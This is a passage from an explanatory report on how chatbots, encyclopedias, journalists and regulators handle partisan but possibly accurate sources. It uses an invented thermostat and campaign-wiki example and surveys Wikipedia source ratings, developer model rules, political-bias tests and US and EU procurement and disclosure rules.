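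The thermostat case meets fewer of the conditions. Many claims about the update are easy to check against the manufacturer's release notes or owners' photographs of the old menu. But only the company's internal documents could confirm a wiki's claim about motive, such as that the manufacturer removed the feature to sell a newer model.

The manufacturer also knows about every update and refund, while volunteers know only what owners or reporters have told them. If the wiki's entry doesn't mention a refund, the contributor may have chosen to leave it out or may never have heard of it. Ignorance can't explain the manufacturer's silence about its own refunds, but it may have other reasons to keep quiet. Its lawyers may worry about admitting fault, and a public reply to a small wiki could draw attention to the complaint. Both are drawbacks of publishing, and Kartik and colleagues found that competition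 can backfire when publishing has drawbacks for the publisher.

Hiding a lost feature is also fairly easy, since American companies usually have no duty to announce the loss. And the reader may be too trusting. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit almost never mentioned that the sites they cited were partisan, which suggests they may not account for what such sites leave out.

A chatbot therefore shouldn't assume that the wiki and the manufacturer have together revealed everything. Reading both is still much better than reading one, especially since each side is likely to know the facts that the other has a reason to omit.

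### Does having a stake make a source less reliable?

Common sense suggests that a source's bias is a reason to trust it less. Goldman argues that a listener is justified in trusting an unbiased expert more than a clearly biased one if the two disagree and the listener has no other basis for choosing. An expert can be biased without lying. For example, someone who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain kind of lawsuit needs a reputation for strong testimony, and this may affect their sincere opinions.

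Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the research funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the research funded by drug companies. This gap doesn't show which conclusions were wrong. The companies may have described similar results more favourably, funded research on more promising drugs, or left bad results unpublished. Leaving out bad results is selection, and it could produce the gap even if every published study were accurate.

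A shared bias is harder to detect than a financial one. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, in which case its members' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The same could happen on a wiki whose contributors all distrust manufacturers, or in a trade association whose members all dislike regulation.

Having a stake in a subject can also make a source better informed. A technician who campaigns for the right to repair may have opened hundreds of thermostats, while a neutral reporter may never have seen inside one. Campaigners also keep working on a subject after news coverage ends, so they are more likely to find a second affected model or a reversal that others missed. Companies have a stake too, and their engineers usually know more about a product than anyone else.

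An advocate's opponents also have a reason to check its work. The manufacturer will probably read the thermostat entry more carefully than any neutral reader would, and it can demand a correction or threaten to sue for libel. Suppose this pressure makes the wiki drop half of its true reports but four-fifths of its false ones. The probability of a report falls from 0.9 to 0.45 if the claim is true and from 0.05 to 0.01 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio rises from 18 to 45. The wiki would cover less, but each entry would deserve more trust. This protection is uneven because American law largely shields a wiki's owner from liability for what users post, contributors may be anonymous, and a company may not know that an entry exists. Legal threats can also remove a larger share of true reports than of false ones, if contributors give up on anything a rich company disputes.

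How much weight a campaigner's factual claims deserve depends on whether having a stake mainly affects which facts a source reports or also makes it report more false ones. If it affects only selection, a campaigner's specific factual claims deserve as much weight as anyone else's. If it also doubles the careful wiki's rate of false reports to 0.1, the probability of a removal after reading the entry falls from 0.82 to 0.69. That drop matters, but it is smaller than the one from carelessness, which has nothing to do with politics. An audit could test whether a stake leads to more false reports by comparing error rates in campaigners' and neutral publishers' accounts of the same events.

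The problem is harder when every available source has a stake. Guerrero suggests in *Living with Ignorance* that this may be our usual situation with experts, and it is certainly common with obscure products, where the shopper may have only the campaigner and the manufacturer. But a known stake can help, because it makes some statements unusually credible. A manufacturer has little reason to announce falsely that it removed a feature from products people had paid for. If it would admit a real removal with probability 0.3 and announce an imaginary one with probability 0.001, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 300 and raises the probability of a removal from 0.2 to 0.99. Similarly, if the wiki reports that the manufacturer gave every owner a refund, the shopper has good reason to believe it.

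## How do encyclopedias, journalists and regulators handle partisan sources?

Encyclopedia editors, journalists and government agencies rely on material from campaigners and companies, and they had rules for handling it long before chatbots existed. Wikipedia's rules are the most explicit. Volunteers write them separately for each language, and *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) counts more than two hundred language editions. The Wikipedia rules below are from the English edition.

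### Bias and reliability are separate questions

Bias alone is not a reason to exclude a source under Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Under the site's guideline on reliable sources, editors consider whether a publisher has a reputation for checking facts, and can sometimes treat a partisan source as the best evidence of what one side believes. When a biased source gives an opinion, editors should attribute it to that source in the text.

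Under the policy, editors should also state uncontested facts directly, because adding "according to campaigners" can make them look disputed. If the manufacturer's release notes confirm that the thermostat lost a feature, an editor would write that the manufacturer removed it. "Crippled" is a judgment, so the editor would attribute it to whoever used the word.

Wikipedia also distinguishes due weight from equal weight. Articles must represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Each view gets space according to its prominence in those sources, so a view that appears in few of them gets little, and one that almost nobody holds may get none. This works when there is plenty of coverage to weigh. If only two newspapers have mentioned a thermostat, once each, Wikipedia would probably not have an article about it,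 but a chatbot still has to answer a shopper who asks about it.

Wikipedia editors generally can't cite user-written websites, including open wikis and Wikipedia itself. They therefore couldn't cite the Consumer Rights Wiki's thermostat entry, but they could cite a court filing or news report it links to. Some of the wiki's other sources might not meet Wikipedia's stricter standard.

### How editors rate advocacy groups

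When editors keep arguing about the same publisher, they record the outcome on Wikipedia's perennial sources list, which dates from 2018. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus" and "generally unreliable". Editors can also deprecate a source, which generally prohibits its use, or put it on a spam blacklist that blocks links to it. They settle the ratings in public discussions. These were some of the ratings in June 2025:

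| Publisher | Rating | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, a human rights group | Generally reliable | Reliable for facts, though editors may want more neutral wording |
| Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American hate groups | Generally reliable on that subject | Biased as an advocacy group, so editors should attribute its views, especially its labels |
| The American Conservative, a magazine published by an advocacy organisation | No consensus | Many editors wouldn't use it for facts, and its opinions always need attribution |
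| Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank | No consensus | Reliable on Australian defence, but linked to the defence industry and the government, so it needs attribution |
| Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site | Deprecated | Usable only for its own opinions, with attribution |
| SourceWatch, a wiki run by the Center for Media and Democracy | Generally unreliable | It is an open wiki |

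SourceWatch is the closest match to the Consumer Rights Wiki, because an advocacy group runs it. The only reason given for its low rating on the perennial sources list is that it is an open wiki. Amnesty also campaigns, but has the highest rating. So campaigning alone doesn't decide a publisher's rating, although it often affects how editors should cite the publisher.

Some entries for ordinary reference sites are also relevant to incident databases. Statista, which collects statistics from other publishers, is rated "generally unreliable" because the numbers aren't its own. Editors may use it to find the original source, but should cite that source instead. AllMovie gets the same rating because it now copies material from Wikipedia's parent organisation, so citing it would be circular. By the same reasoning, an editor could use the AI Incident Database to find a news report but should cite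 the report.

### One organisation, three ratings

In 2024, about 120 Wikipedia editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They rated it generally reliable on most subjects, including American hate groups, but generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and related antisemitism. On antisemitism that doesn't involve Israel or Zionism, they found it roughly reliable but said each case should be judged separately.

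The editors gave the ADL the lowest rating on this subject partly because it acts as a pro-Israeli advocacy group there. They also concluded that it had repeatedly published false or misleading statements about the conflict and not retracted them. In Bayesian terms, they judged that its rate of false reports was high on this subject and acceptable on others. They reached that judgment collectively, without measuring the rates.

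The ADL also keeps a database of hate symbols, which is an advocacy-run reference work. The editors roughly agreed that it is reliable for whether a symbol exists and for straightforward facts about it, but not for more complex details, such as the symbol's history. By a similar standard, the wiki's thermostat entry would be reliable for which feature disappeared and when, but not for why the company removed it.

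The ADL condemned the decision as part of a campaign to delegitimise the organisation, and more than 40 Jewish organisations also objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions. ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) argues that bias still shapes Wikipedia and that nobody has reviewed the work of editors the site has since banned. The ADL has an interest in discrediting a site that downgraded it, but readers can check the edits it complains about.

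### Is the list itself slanted?

Conservatives have made the most prominent complaints about the list. The Media Research Center, an American group that campaigns against what it considers liberal bias in the media, calls it a blacklist. In *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, published on the center's site, Olohan (2025) accuses Wales of playing down the list's effect on right-leaning outlets. The Week's *Wikipedia* quotes Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder and now one of its main critics, as saying that the list "blatantly favors left-leaning media", since it rates MSNBC as reliable and largely bars Fox News and the *New York Post*.

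*How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* compares similar outlets. The *New York Post*, a right-leaning tabloid, is generally unreliable, while the left-leaning *New York Daily News* is generally reliable. The essay also objects that editors are easier on some state-owned outlets than on American conservatives. Its examples include China Daily, which has no consensus, and Al Jazeera, which is generally reliable. (The list does record that most editors consider Al Jazeera biased on the Arab–Israeli conflict.)

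*The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025), by The Wikipedian, calls the Media Research Center's critique exaggerated and accuses it of false equivalence. Defenders point out that Wikipedia's editors have rejected left-wing sites too, including Occupy Democrats, AlterNet and Daily Kos. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta defends Wikipedia's process because the rules are public and anyone who follows them can take part.

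Counting the rejected outlets on each side can't show whether editors are biased. A list could reject more conservative outlets because they published more false stories or because editors judged them more strictly. A better test would compare the ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar error rates, as measured by people who don't know which outlet published each story. The open process helps critics find questionable decisions, but the volunteers who take part may not represent the public.

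Baigutanova and colleagues reported in 2023 that after Wikipedia editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two-thirds. Dolma 3 includes Wikipedia directly in its training data, so these ratings also affect which campaigners' facts reach a model trained on it. DiResta goes further and argues that whoever controls what Wikipedia considers reliable also controls what machines learn, but that is too strong because models also learn from many other sources.

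Critics also object to the neutrality policy itself. The Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026) argues that editors gradually changed what "neutral" means, starting in August 2005, when they began discouraging undue weight for discredited ideas. Sanger questions limiting articles to "significant views". The limit gives editors a lot of discretion, because they first decide which sources are reliable and then which views in those sources are significant. Without some limit, though, an article on vaccines would have to present every theory about them.

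### Pressure and change since 2025

In August 2025, two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about alleged bias. Senator Ted Cruz sent the foundation his own letter about bias that October. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to the House inquiry, argues in *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) that Comer and Mace were trying to expose volunteer editors and that Congress has no authority to investigate a private site's editorial decisions.

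The Wikimedia Foundation's plan for 2025–26 includes work on common standards for the neutrality policies of different language editions. Academics have also criticized new guidelines on neutrality. *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) objects that the guidelines treat Wikipedia's definition of neutrality as the only valid one, when people often disagree even about what "reliable source" means. It also disputes the guidelines' claim that Wikipedia becomes more neutral over time.

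Wikipedia editors blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, after press reports that it planned to identify anonymous editors. In early 2026 they deprecated Grokipedia and blacklisted archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, after it altered some of its copies. The archive.today decision matters to campaign wikis because an archived copy may be the only proof that a company once advertised a feature.

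In June 2026, editors banned Sanger indefinitely. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that Sanger had promoted a proposal to protect "currently disfavoured views and groups" from bias. The editors said they banned him for recruiting supporters outside Wikipedia to influence the discussion, which he denies. Wikipedia has good reason to stop people from recruiting outsiders to sway its debates, but banning a leading critic makes the process look less open than DiResta describes.

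### Looking up the publisher

Professional fact-checkers use a faster method called lateral reading. They glance at an unfamiliar website, then leave it and search for what others have written about its publisher. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described the method after watching 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites.

In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians. The College is a small group whose founders split from the Academy in 2002 over its support for adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. The fact-checkers all judged the Academy more reliable, while many historians thought both sites were reliable and most students preferred the College. The historians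 and students had mostly stayed on the sites and judged them by features such as logos and layout.

Another task used an article about the minimum wage from a site belonging to the Employment Policies Institute. Despite its neutral name, the institute has close ties to a public relations firm that works for the restaurant industry. Lateral reading can therefore expose company campaigns as well as activist ones.

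This study compared professions and was not an experiment, so fact-checkers may have done better for other reasons. A later field study by Wineburg and colleagues is stronger evidence that the habit itself helps. Teachers in one school district gave 271 high school students six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading and related strategies. These students improved significantly more at judging online material than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the two groups but did not assign students at random.

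Lateral reading has its own weakness, because the other sites may be partisan too. Someone who looks up the American College of Pediatricians will soon find that the Southern Poverty Law Center calls it a hate group, but the center is itself an advocacy group, and Wikipedia's editors would attribute the label to it. Lateral reading also evaluates the publisher rather than the claim. The shopper could use it to learn that the wiki's owner campaigns for right-to-repair laws, but would still need the release notes to find out whether the feature is gone.

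### What newsrooms require

News organisations often use material from campaigners, but they are supposed to tell the audience where it came from. The BBC's 2019 editorial guidelines tell producers to label footage from third parties with an interest in the subject, such as charities and environmental groups, and to use it only if they have a clear editorial reason. The guidelines also warn staff not to assume that academics or people from charities and think tanks are unbiased, and ask them to disclose a contributor's affiliations and funding when relevant.

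The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, similarly tells reporters in its code to identify their sources clearly so that the public can judge the sources' reliability and motives. It also tells them to give the people they criticise a chance to respond, which partly corrects for the selective use of facts. A reporter who asked the thermostat's manufacturer for comment might learn about the refund that the wiki left out, though asking doesn't always work, as What Hi-Fi? found with Bose.

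Journalists don't always follow these rules. Justin Lewis and colleagues at Cardiff University found in 2008 that about 60% of the British newspaper stories they examined came wholly or mainly from news agency copy or public relations material. A newspaper's report on the thermostat could therefore be the company's announcement published under a reporter's name.

### Evidence sent to regulators

American agencies invite interested parties to submit evidence. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final version. It posts most comments online, so opponents can read and answer each other's evidence.

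Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined what commenters cited in 40 federal consultations on AI. They started with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the citations. The researchers then estimated how many citations each type of commenter would include at a given length:

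expected citations = 4.01 × group ratio × (words ÷ typical number of words)^1.261

Businesses have a group ratio of 1, so a typical business comment has about four citations. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected number of citations by about 2.4.

| Commenter | Group ratio | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
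| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did in texts of equal length. They cited more of every kind of source, including research, law and government documents. This is evidence against the assumption that campaigners mostly offer opinion while companies supply facts.

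But trade associations, which usually represent businesses, also cited much more than individual firms did, and the difference between trade associations and civil society groups was not statistically significant. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms citing informal sources and associations citing legal and government ones. The figure of 2.3 therefore overstates the contrast between campaigners and industry.

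More citations don't make a comment more accurate or less selective. A campaigner could cite ten sound studies and leave out ten others. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether the sources supported the claims. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the range of options for policymakers, because these groups cite many kinds of evidence. But they also say these groups draw on "whatever sources support their position", which sounds more like advocacy.

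Earlier research suggests that this kind of selection is common. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Furnas and colleagues, which examined the research used by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with each party. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. A 2017 study found that opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on research that was not peer-reviewed or whose authors had conflicts of interest.

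Interested parties also cite themselves. In the AI consultations, 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. A long list of references can therefore be circular, whatever the commenter's politics, and an agency has to check who wrote the sources to notice.

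The study also doesn't show that citations persuade regulators. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Love analysed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

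### Which parts need a person with time

Wikipedia's editors, journalists and regulators all use partisan material, but they try to show readers who supplied it, and they prefer evidence that others can check. Wikipedia does the most to judge a publisher separately on each subject.

A chatbot could copy some of these practices within a single answer by naming the wiki, opening the filing behind an entry and running one extra search on the publisher. That last step, known as lateral reading, suits a chatbot best because fact-checkers developed it to save time. But it requires independent pages about the publisher, and a search for a small wiki's name may return mostly the wiki's own pages.

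Other parts take days or months. A reporter can phone the manufacturer and wait for a reply, and an agency can keep a consultation open until opponents have responded. Rating the ADL took 120 people two months. A chatbot can look up that rating quickly, but the editors' list covers only publishers they have argued about repeatedly, and a new campaign wiki may never get that much attention. If the chatbot has to rate the wiki itself, it does so in seconds, usually in a private conversation where neither the wiki's contributors nor the manufacturer can object.

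## What do AI developers and governments ask of models?

AI developers have published many rules about a model's own political opinions, but very few about how it should use a source that is both partisan and accurate. The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral, but hasn't explained what that means for citations.

### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI asks the assistant to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". On subjects with several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant ones and give each attention according to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it. This is close to Wikipedia's rule on due weight and has the same weakness when only three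 or four pages discuss a product. OpenAI doesn't explain in these rules how to tell whether a source is reliable.

The rules cover framing better than selection. On sensitive or controversial subjects, the assistant should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a specific source. A chatbot could tell the shopper that the Consumer Rights Wiki accuses the manufacturer of having "crippled" the thermostat, but it shouldn't use the word as its own. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to pursue an agenda through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It isn't clear that this rule applies to a chatbot that omits the manufacturer's refund because the wiki omitted it, since the chatbot has no agenda.

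Objectivity is also only a default, which users and outside developers can change. A trade association or a group of repair campaigners could build a chatbot on OpenAI's models that gives its side's view. In ChatGPT itself, though, OpenAI doesn't want third parties' customisation to introduce biases or omissions that would make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

A later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That could matter if the shopper asks why the manufacturer crippled the thermostat, because the question assumes that it did. OpenAI lists no change to its rules on sources, but the update also included small edits that the company didn't describe.

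Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution for its Claude models, on 21 January 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that it prefers broad principles to specific rules because models need to exercise judgment in new situations. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude but concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. The company asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, to prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

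The constitution mentions "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of the conservative Media Research Center, quotes this phrase and objects that Anthropic does little to explain how Claude judges reliability. The center is an advocate and also accuses Claude of favouring left-wing sources, but its narrower complaint is fair, because the phrase doesn't cover how a model should treat a reliable website that advocates for a cause.

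The most direct instruction about slanted sources seems to come from xAI, which publishes system prompts for its Grok models, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation. In a version from July 2025, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and that it didn't need to tell the user so. Looking for other parties' accounts is good advice, but Grok should disclose the assumption, because otherwise the shopper would get an answer adjusted for a slant without learning whose slant it was. xAI has changed its prompts often, so this instruction may no longer apply.

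Google offers less guidance. As of 2025, its overview of the Gemini app described Gemini as designed to offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. This addresses the balance of Gemini's answers but not the allegiances of the sources they draw on.

A model with good judgment could work out from these general rules how to treat the wiki sensibly. It would attribute the loaded words to the wiki, look for the company's account and admit what it doesn't know. But in NewsGuard's election audit, chatbots almost never told users that a site was partisan, so developers probably can't rely on models to work this out from general rules.

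### Tests of political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political slant, and neither grades the choice of sources. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 subjects, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model checks each answer for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- amplifying the user's slant
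- dismissing the user's view
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of bias. The company left web search out of the test because separate systems find and select the sources. Those systems determine whether the shopper's chatbot reads the wiki.

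The result is also out of date, since OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a broader set of tests for how well models follow the *Model Spec*. A suite like this could test the rule about reliable sources, but the testers would first have to decide which sources count as reliable.

Anthropic released its test in November 2025. Fortune (2025) connected the timing with the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI". The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 subjects. One pair might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. A model counts as even-handed on a pair if it engages with both requests equally well:

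even-handedness = pairs with equally good answers ÷ all pairs

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused.

A Claude model did the grading, which is a weakness because Claude was one of the models being compared. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked.

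A model could score 100% on this test while taking every fact in both essays from one campaign's website, or fail it while using excellent sources. Even-handedness towards users and care with sources are separate skills, and developers have published scores only for even-handedness.

One outside study does assess sources. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. If failing on accuracy means containing a factual error, at least 54% of the answers failed only on bias or sources. That figure depends on what Forum AI considers a good source, and it doesn't separate poor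 sourcing from bias.

Adapting Anthropic's method to sources would be fairly simple. Testers could give a model two equally well-documented entries, one from a repair campaigner's wiki and one from a trade association's database, and compare how often it uses each one and how often it names the publisher.

### What the US government requires

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't directly regulate what chatbots tell the public. But vendors often sell similar models to everyone, so a change they make for the government could reach the public too.

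The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires a model not to manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

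*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells federal agencies how to apply the order. The memo, issued on 11 December 2025 by the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies, requires new contracts for language models to include terms on both principles. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued its guidance in May. Agencies must also let their staff report answers that violate the principles. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

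Most of the memo is about paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, instructions for users and a way to send feedback. Agencies may choose to request bias test results, the system prompts that guide the model when reliable information is contradictory or open to interpretation, and information about features that make the model cite its sources. Vought gives no guidance on which sources a model should cite.

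The two principles don't forbid citing an advocacy group. If a federal employee asked about the thermostat, a model could satisfy "truth-seeking" by reporting the wiki's account and noting that the manufacturer's differs. Naming the wiki would also help with "ideological neutrality", because the user could see whose judgment the answer contained. Repeating "crippled" without attribution would be harder to defend, though a vendor could reply that it hadn't intentionally built the word into the model.

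Vendors may become too cautious. An employee might report any answer that cites the Southern Poverty Law Center or the Heritage Foundation, even if the cited fact is accurate. If answering complaints is more trouble than losing a few useful citations, a vendor has a reason to steer its model away from advocacy groups altogether. Nobody seems to have documented a vendor doing this, and an agency that needed those groups' evidence could object.

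The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since drafted its own contract clause. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the March and June drafts. The March draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. The June draft dropped the example but kept the principles. It also limited the clause to models that process government data, and required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a violation before charging it for the model's removal.

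Civil-liberties groups and technology companies both objected to the neutrality provision. In a joint comment, the privacy group EPIC (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked the GSA to delete it. They argue that developers can't implement or measure undefined terms such as "objectivity", and that the government could use its own benchmarks to punish models it dislikes. These groups are advocates, but large firms with very different interests, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also raised concerns about the principles, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

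*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA issued the final clause around 1 October 2026, with some changes in response to comments. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Vought's memo separately requires agencies to put the principles into their contracts until December 2027, when the memo lapses unless the office renews it.

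### What Europe requires instead

The European Union has no equivalent rule on ideological neutrality. Its AI Act mainly requires developers to disclose information, and one of these duties is relevant to advocacy sources. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary asks them to list the top 10% of the website domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller firms can list fewer. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce this duty in August 2026.

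A wiki with 1,300 articles could well make such a list, since most websites are much smaller. An outsider could then learn that a commercial model's developer had scraped the wiki, which is usually impossible now. But the list wouldn't show how many of the wiki's pages were kept after filtering or whether they changed any of the model's answers.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest search engines, including Google Search, to assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and media pluralism. The Commission could use this law to question how a search engine ranks partisan sites, but the law doesn't require a chatbot to tell users that a source campaigns for a cause.

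### Labels from outside raters

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its reliability ratings now appear "in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, shows a score beside each rated source the chatbot cites. NewsGuard mentions no agreement with OpenAI or Google. The extension changes only what a subscriber sees, so the score doesn't reach the model or make its wording more careful.

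Labels like these save each reader from having to investigate a publisher. A journalist can spend hours on one, and thousands of people can then use the result in a second. In its announcement, NewsGuard cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, which it scores at 15 out of 100. A reader who didn't know TASS would learn something important from that score.

NewsGuard scores publishers on nine criteria. The most heavily weighted is whether a site repeatedly publishes false or egregiously misleading content. Another is whether it separates news from opinion. A site with a point of view can meet this criterion as long as it discloses that view and doesn't egregiously cherry-pick facts in its news reporting. A careful advocacy site could therefore score well, and the criteria at least cover selective use of facts.

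The label would still help the thermostat's buyer very little. NewsGuard mainly rates news and information sites, so a small campaign wiki may have no score. Even a score would be a single number for the whole publisher, and it couldn't show that the wiki is reliable about which feature disappeared but less reliable about the company's motives. Wikipedia's editors needed three separate ratings for the Anti-Defamation League because of this problem.

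Conservatives object that raters have political leanings. The Media Research Center has calculated that NewsGuard gives left-leaning outlets much higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical and publishes its reasons for each score. As with Wikipedia's source list, a gap between the two sides can't show whether the raters are biased. Lin and colleagues offered better evidence in 2023, when they compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites and found that the raters largely agreed. This makes it unlikely that NewsGuard's scores reflect only one company's prejudices, though raters who share an outlook could also share a bias.

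The commercial objection has become stronger since June, when NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot for $6 a month. It answers only from about 12,000 sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, a third of the more than 36,000 it has rated. NewsGuard shares revenue equally with the news publishers the chatbot cites, and selected partners also get half the subscription revenue from customers they bring in. The company therefore competes with the chatbots it audits and rates publishers that help it find customers. It can reply that its partners range from *The Atlantic* to the libertarian magazine *Reason*, and that it would lose its main asset if people stopped trusting its scores. Both points are reasonable, but readers should still know about the arrangement.

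The same interest can affect how a company presents its figures. In the May announcement, NewsGuard called it "alarming" that leading chatbots repeated false claims about 29% of the time. The failure rate in NPR's August test was similar, though the questions and scoring differed, and NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

It is also unclear how much labels change what people believe. Aslett and colleagues tested NewsGuard's extension in a randomised trial published in 2022. On average, the labels did not measurably improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their belief in false claims. News quality did improve somewhat among the people who had been reading the least reliable news. The trial tested labels on search results and social media. A label beside a chatbot's citation might work better, or people might ignore it because they seldom open the links.

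### Ranking whole classes of site lower

A search engine or AI developer could instead rank all advocacy sites lower. This would take little effort and wouldn't require judging individual claims. It would help against partisan sites that pose as local newspapers, if someone had identified them. It would also treat repair campaigners and trade associations alike, if applied honestly.

Its effect on an obscure subject depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a search engine multiplies each page's relevance by a weight for its type of site, and the chatbot reads the top ten results:

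ranking score = relevance × weight for the type of site

In an invented example, the wiki's thermostat entry has a relevance score of 0.9, the manufacturer's notice has 0.8, and ten shop pages that don't mention the lost feature have 0.5 each. With a weight of 0.6 for advocacy sites, the wiki's score falls to 0.54, which puts it in second place, and the chatbot still reads it. With a weight of 0.5, its score falls to 0.45, below all ten shop pages, and the chatbot reads the manufacturer's notice and nine shop pages instead. A modest increase in the penalty can therefore remove the only independent account of the change from what the chatbot reads.

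Penalising advocacy sources would do little harm to answers on popular subjects, but it would matter on subjects where little has been written except by advocates. Answers on those subjects would probably become more favourable to the company without becoming more accurate. Penalising company pages as well would avoid that bias but could leave the chatbot with nothing useful to read.

Someone would also have to decide which sites count as advocacy-run, including borderline cases such as the AI Incident Database. A penalty that fell mainly on one side's groups might also count as an intentional partisan judgment in models that the US government buys.

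A narrower rule would rank an advocacy page lower only when the search has found enough independent pages reporting the same facts. That would reduce the influence of campaigners and trade associations on well-covered subjects but keep their evidence where little else exists. The rule would work only if the search engine recognised copies and didn't count them as independent.

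## What does a well-calibrated citation look like?

A well-calibrated citation states a claim with the confidence and attribution that the source's record on that kind of claim warrants. Developers' published rules don't cover how a chatbot could do this with a campaign wiki, so the procedure below is an untested proposal.

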